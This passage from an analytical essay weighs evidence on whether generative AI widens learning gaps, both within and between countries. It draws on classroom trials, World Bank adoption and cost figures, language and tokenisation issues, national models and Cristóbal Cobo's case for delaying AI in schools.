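A newer trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), found a similar pattern among American undergraduates. It gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use any AI tool in half the sessions and none in the rest. Everyone then took a test without help. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher, and about three-quarters of that advantage remained a week later.

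Gains tended to be larger for students with higher college grades and admission-test scores, and Contractor and Reyes conclude that access to AI may widen learning gaps. Their caution is justified, because the average gain was only a third of a question on a five-question test, and dividing 211 students into four ability groups leaves about fifty in each. The weakest students at a selective American college also differ greatly from the weakest in a Romanian village school.

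Unlike the Turkish students, these students learned more, even though they had ordinary chatbots without safeguards. How they used them may explain the difference. More than half of those with access asked the AI to explain concepts, and just under a third asked it to draft text. About half of the users mostly worked with the AI, and their gains in test scores lasted. About a third mostly had it do the work, and the improvement in their essays disappeared once they had to write alone. This fits Cobo's mechanism well, but students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better prepared to begin with.

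Some evidence from outside these trials suggests that gaps could narrow. The mathematics platform in Uruguay seemed to help poorer pupils more, although it was not generative AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is designed to withhold answers and make them reflect on their strategy. The study doesn't show that these students caught up with others.

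The evidence gives fair support to one part of Cobo's mechanism, that students who hand their work to AI tend to learn less than those who use it to understand the material. The claim that stronger students gain more rests mainly on the Nigerian trial. The American trial supports it more weakly, and the Turkish trial doesn't support it.

### Changing teaching and examinations

Cobo, Almeida and Munoz-Najar want schools to teach AI literacy in every subject, which overlaps with the critical digital literacy in Cobo's book. They also want continuous, practical training for teachers, exams that measure critical thinking, fairer access to technology and skills, and rigorous trials before any national rollout.

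Governments have already trained many teachers. In Romania, nearly 83,000, close to half the workforce, have gone through the national digital teaching programme. The World Bank post describes training in AI as uneven and often theoretical. In Bulgaria, a 2024 expert review for the education ministry, cited by Spasova and colleagues, concluded that teachers' additional qualifications had not led to the necessary improvement in teaching. Chiran and colleagues recommend coaching, classroom observation and local mentors instead of more courses. This sounds sensible, though none of the trials compared one kind of training with another. The Nigerian teachers had only a three-day course, but they also had a detailed guide for every session.

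Getting more teachers to use AI may not help. Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish mathematics trial, later ran an experiment on teachers' use of AI with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a Turkish private school chain, reported in the draft study "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching". In FutureEd's *From the Field*, Sungu suggests that teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results aren't good enough.

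Chiran and colleagues propose letting students use AI for drafts and feedback during the year, and marking them on how they reason and check the AI's output. High-stakes exams would have explicit rules on which uses are allowed and which are forbidden. This would give schools a reason to teach the skills Cobo cares about, but, as with critical digital literacy, well-staffed schools would probably teach them first.

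The case for trials before rollout is the strongest. In the Turkish school, two chatbots built on the same model had clearly different effects on exam results, and neither practice marks nor students' impressions would have revealed the difference. A useful trial would test students without AI and report results by income and earlier attainment. Chiran and colleagues ask for similar monitoring in Romania, with results broken down by region, background, disability and minority status.

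They also recommend giving AI support to disadvantaged schools first. This idea deserves more attention than the World Bank post gives it. An effective tool given only to struggling schools can narrow the gap between them and other schools, even if the strongest students in each school gain most. The gap within each school might still grow.

In an October 2026 interview with Pérez Vilar (2026), *Con los niños se podría empezar por hablarles de la inteligencia artificial*, Cobo suggested that adults could start by talking to younger children about AI without letting them use it. He doesn't favour strict age limits, and thinks that a gradual, taught introduction could produce more critical users. The Turkish, Nigerian and American trials all involved teenagers or adults, so they can't show whether delaying use helps younger children. Schools also control only part of a child's exposure. Chiran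 and colleagues found that Romanian students often use AI outside formal schooling. A child with a phone and little supervision may well try a chatbot before any teacher mentions one.

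## How could AI widen gaps between countries?

People in the poorest countries hardly use AI at all. This gap is more basic than the main worry within countries, which is that two students with the same chatbot learn different amounts from it. The gap between countries could last or grow because AI and the equipment it runs on cost money, models cover some languages and cultures much better than others, and a handful of companies in a few countries control the technology.

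### Who uses AI

Two World Bank publications compare ChatGPT use in countries grouped by income. The adoption figures below come from the *World Development Report 2026*, and the figures on visits come from *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026).

| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | How many times more visits per internet user high-income countries made, May 2025 |
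|---|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% | – |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 3 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 8 |
| Low | 0.7% | nearly 50 |

The gaps between whole populations are wider than the table shows, because it covers only people who are online. According to a World Bank brief on practical AI, 2.2 billion people are still offline. However, ChatGPT figures exaggerate the lag in some middle-income countries, above all China, where other companies dominate. Mahler and colleagues also cite a measure that covers several AI services. By that measure, less than 10% of working-age people use AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa.

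These figures are well over a year old, and AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. The World Bank estimates that poorer countries adopted the steam engine about 80 years after rich ones, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But the poorest countries have not kept up. In April 2026 the World Bank (2026) put their share of ChatGPT use at under 1%.

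### When free is not enough

Many chatbots have a free version that usually limits how much people can use it or how good the answers are. In *Cartografías en borrador* ("Draft maps"), a November 2025 essay, Cobo argues that these versions let people try a tool but not use it in depth, and that this isn't enough for them to learn deeply.

He doesn't explain how the limits get in the way, but a student working through a page of algebra with a chatbot, for example, may need dozens of exchanges in an evening. If she reaches the limit halfway, she has to stop or continue with a weaker model, while a student with a paid account carries on. Over a school year, she could lose a lot of practice.

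The Nigerian after-school trial is a partial counterexample, since De Simone and colleagues found gains with a free chatbot. But those students also had a computer lab, an internet connection and a teacher in the room, which a free chatbot account doesn't provide.

Using even a free chatbot requires mobile data. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to Mahler and colleagues, and food already takes about 60%. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access, the World Bank reports. Even if access were free, a chatbot that communicates in writing would be of little use to the 89% of ten-year-olds in the region who could not read and understand a simple text.

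In *100 Student Voices on AI and Education*, Cobo, Bertrand and Munoz Najar (2024) recorded what students said about access. They held group discussions with students from one institution in each of ten countries: Cameroon, Colombia, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Mali, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru and Rwanda. The institution in Peru was a technical training institute, and the other nine were universities. The groups met on Microsoft Teams, in English, French or Spanish, and discussed how they used AI, what worried them and whether their institutions were ready for it.

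Students in all ten countries used AI for their studies. ChatGPT was free, but other tools required a subscription, which excluded students who couldn't afford one unless their university paid. Unreliable connections made AI harder to use in parts of Cameroon and Rwanda. Even so, students in poorer countries tended to see AI as a possible equaliser. One Ethiopian economics student used it to summarise difficult articles from behind paywalls. Another Ethiopian, quoted in the World Bank's *100 student voices on AI and education*, said that unequal access "creates a gap in learning opportunities".

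The study records what some students thought in 2024, and free versions of AI tools have changed a good deal since. It can't measure a gap between countries, because it includes no rich country and has no quantitative measurements. Its authors say the results don't generalise to a larger population. (They report 100 participants, but their list of institutions adds up to 111.) Everyone who took part was already in higher education and could join a video call, so the people with the worst access were missing. Georgian, Indonesian and Ethiopian students presumably had to speak a foreign language, which makes the study a poor source on students who struggle with English.

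Cobo and colleagues also used AI to transcribe the recordings, translate notes and draft the country reports. They then used those reports to compare the countries, so the software may have removed some of the variation in what students said.

### What a school system pays

A student can use a free account, but a ministry of education can't rely on free accounts for millions of children. *Costing AI Use in Education in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a 2026 World Bank working paper, addresses this problem. Michael Trucano and Noah Yarrow explain its main idea in the World Bank's *Budgeting for AI in education* (2026). Ministries first bought laptops and software outright, and risked them soon going out of date. Later they paid flat subscriptions, and risked nobody using them. With generative AI they often pay for each use, so the bill can rise without warning.

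If AI cost $1 per pupil per month, a price invented for illustration, it would cost $10 per pupil over a ten-month school year. Low-income countries spend an average of $55 per child on education each year, according to the World Bank's *How to boost learning in low-income countries*. In a country spending that average, AI would take 18% of the education budget, or 36% if pupils used it twice as much. The ministry would probably have to ration use, which would put pupils back on something like a free tier.

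The World Bank's *Supporting cost-effective AI adoption in education*, a post that presents the working paper, recommends starting with teachers instead of students. Tools for lesson planning, feedback or coaching need fewer devices and cost less per student. The post also recommends using equipment schools already have and drawing on the funds many governments keep for extending telephone and internet services.

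It adds that ministries should compare the cost of AI with the cost of carrying on as they are. Sub-Saharan Africa would need an extra $6.4 billion a year for primary teachers and $38.7 billion for secondary teachers to meet the United Nations education goal by 2030. This is a fair point about affordability, but it supports using AI only if AI can do some of those teachers' work.

Cheaper technology may remove part of the barrier. The World Bank promotes "small AI", meaning tools that do one job and run on ordinary devices, sometimes without an internet connection. Its best example in education is Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Students used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. The World Bank reports that they gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per student.

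Lower-middle-income countries such as Ghana spend an average of $309 per child a year, so Rori's $5 is under 2% of that. In a low-income country it would be 9%. The real cost could be higher if the $5 leaves out phones and adult supervision. But Rori is good evidence that a useful AI tutor doesn't need laptops or fast internet. It is weaker evidence that the gap between countries will close, since students in rich countries can use small tools as well as large ones.

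### Language and outlook

Cobo also warns that the dominant models, which were trained on Western and mostly English-language text, can impose aesthetics, languages and worldviews that are foreign to the places where people use them. He calls this a new form of "epistemic colonialism". He thinks AI that is inclusive and culturally relevant to each locality is still some way off.

The claim about language is easier to check than the claim about worldviews. Mahler and colleagues report that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses and a disproportionate share of the high-quality text used to build leading models. They conclude that models often lack accuracy and nuance in the languages of poorer countries. Devex's *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* makes the stronger claim that most models don't understand local languages.

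That is too sweeping, because leading chatbots now handle many languages that are rare online, though usually less well than English. The study that Mahler and colleagues cite dates from 2024, and models have improved a lot since, so the gap is probably smaller now. The Nigerian trial doesn't help settle this, because its students were learning English.

Language can also raise the price of using AI. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, and models tend to split languages that are less common in their training data into more tokens. The same lesson may therefore cost a school more in Amharic than in English.

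Several countries and regions have responded by developing their own models. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, made Bulgaria's BgGPT by training open models from abroad further on Bulgarian text, which is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. The World Bank gives Latam-GPT in Latin America and a Southeast Asian language project as other examples of models designed for local languages and cultures. It also reports that small adapted models can beat larger ones on a narrow task, such as detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, though that task is very different from teaching.

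A model can write fluent Bulgarian and still describe a school system, a family or a war as an American textbook would. Further training on local text should help, but it may not remove everything the original model learned. There is clearer evidence from medicine that AI can work badly in a new setting. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Viet Nam because the patients were so different. That model made predictions rather than writing text, so it supports Cobo's point about worldviews only by analogy.

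A national model would not be neutral either. Cobo writes in the same essay that every algorithm encodes a view of the world. If so, a Bulgarian model would encode the view of whoever chose its training texts, and a Roma or Turkish-speaking child in Bulgaria might find that view foreign too.

### Someone else's cloud

Cobo had raised the issue of dependence before generative AI reached schools. For his 2019 book on platform power and digital exclusion, he interviewed eleven experts, including Miguel Brechner, then president of Plan Ceibal. Brechner described a new gap between countries that can have their own "cloud" and those that depend on one run by others. He said Europe, the United States, South Korea and Japan could afford their own, but asked what would happen to countries such as Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Malaysia. He also doubted that governments could enforce their own rules,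 because when a company says "these are my algorithms", a state needs very skilled people to check what is behind them.

Taha Yasseri, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, was more concerned with data. He told Cobo in an interview that people in less developed countries may have no access to data about themselves, while large companies in rich countries do. He said that gaining power over a society once required conquering it, but that someone can now exploit and control it from far away. Yasseri also said that most of the bias in algorithms comes from the data, which over-represent white men in Western industrialised countries. Cobo later gave a similar warning about culture.

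The interviews contain opinions rather than research, and they are more about storage and personal data than AI models. But the concentration they describe has since become extreme in AI. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity and low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to Mahler and colleagues. The biggest American AI companies expect to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

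Mahler and colleagues reply that computing power is easy to trade, so a poor country can use AI without its own data centres. But the country might still not control the service it relies on, because a foreign supplier can raise its prices, change the model in the middle of a school year or leave the market.

Open models are a better answer, because a ministry that has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever the maker does. The World Bank lists several, including Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, but it finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. As another precaution, the World Bank post on costs recommends keeping the AI model separate from the application that teachers and students see, so that the ministry can replace one without the other.

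Uruguay's experience suggests that foreign technology isn't in itself bad for learning. Brechner's own programme began with laptops from an American non-profit, and its most promising results came with a German mathematics platform. But Uruguay had a capable public agency to choose the products and negotiate for them, and a country without one would be in a much weaker position.

### Should poor countries wait?

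In the 2025 essay, Cobo defends an "ethics of delay", which means stopping, looking at the effects and protecting conversation as the first technology of education. He objects to presenting AI in schools as inevitable and says that leaving it out of teaching must always be an option. The World Bank post on costs warns that "not doing anything" could leave countries already disadvantaged by the digital divide even further behind. Fitzgerald (2026) reports a more urgent warning from the Bank in *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*.

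Cobo's position and the Bank's are closer than they sound. Cobo doesn't reject AI on principle, and asks for decisions that suit local conditions and that schools can reverse. The Bank's post is just as critical of haste. It argues that fear of missing out leads to projects that begin before anyone knows who benefits or what they cost, and it recommends well-designed pilots first. A ministry could follow both by running small trials and dropping whatever fails.

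The order of the rollout also helps. *China Education Daily* (2026) summarises the working paper's three-stage plan: tools for teachers, then tools for students in selected grades, subjects or regions, then AI throughout the system. Most students would therefore wait while their teachers learned to use the tools. Starting with teachers could still do harm, since Sungu's Turkish experiment suggests that careless use by teachers can harm teaching too.

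The remaining disagreement is about how much a country loses by waiting, and neither Cobo nor the Bank's post gives a measurement. Uruguay's laptops had no detectable effect on test scores, so a neighbouring country that waited probably lost little in reading and mathematics, though it would have been less ready when the pandemic closed schools. Falling prices are a reason to delay adopting AI, but not for too long, because the share of models that are open is shrinking.

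Schools can also delay only their own use of AI, not their students' use. According to Weatherall (2026), in *Learners in the Age of AI*, young people in poorer countries already use generative AI outside school, probably more than current data suggest. A school that keeps chatbots out of lessons would still need to teach students how to judge chatbots' answers.

The right to leave AI out also means little to a school that can't use it because it has no electricity. Cobo writes in the essay that using technology to include excluded groups requires public policies that guarantee connections, infrastructure and critical literacy. His case for delay therefore applies to teachers' use of AI in class and gives governments no reason to put off connecting the school.
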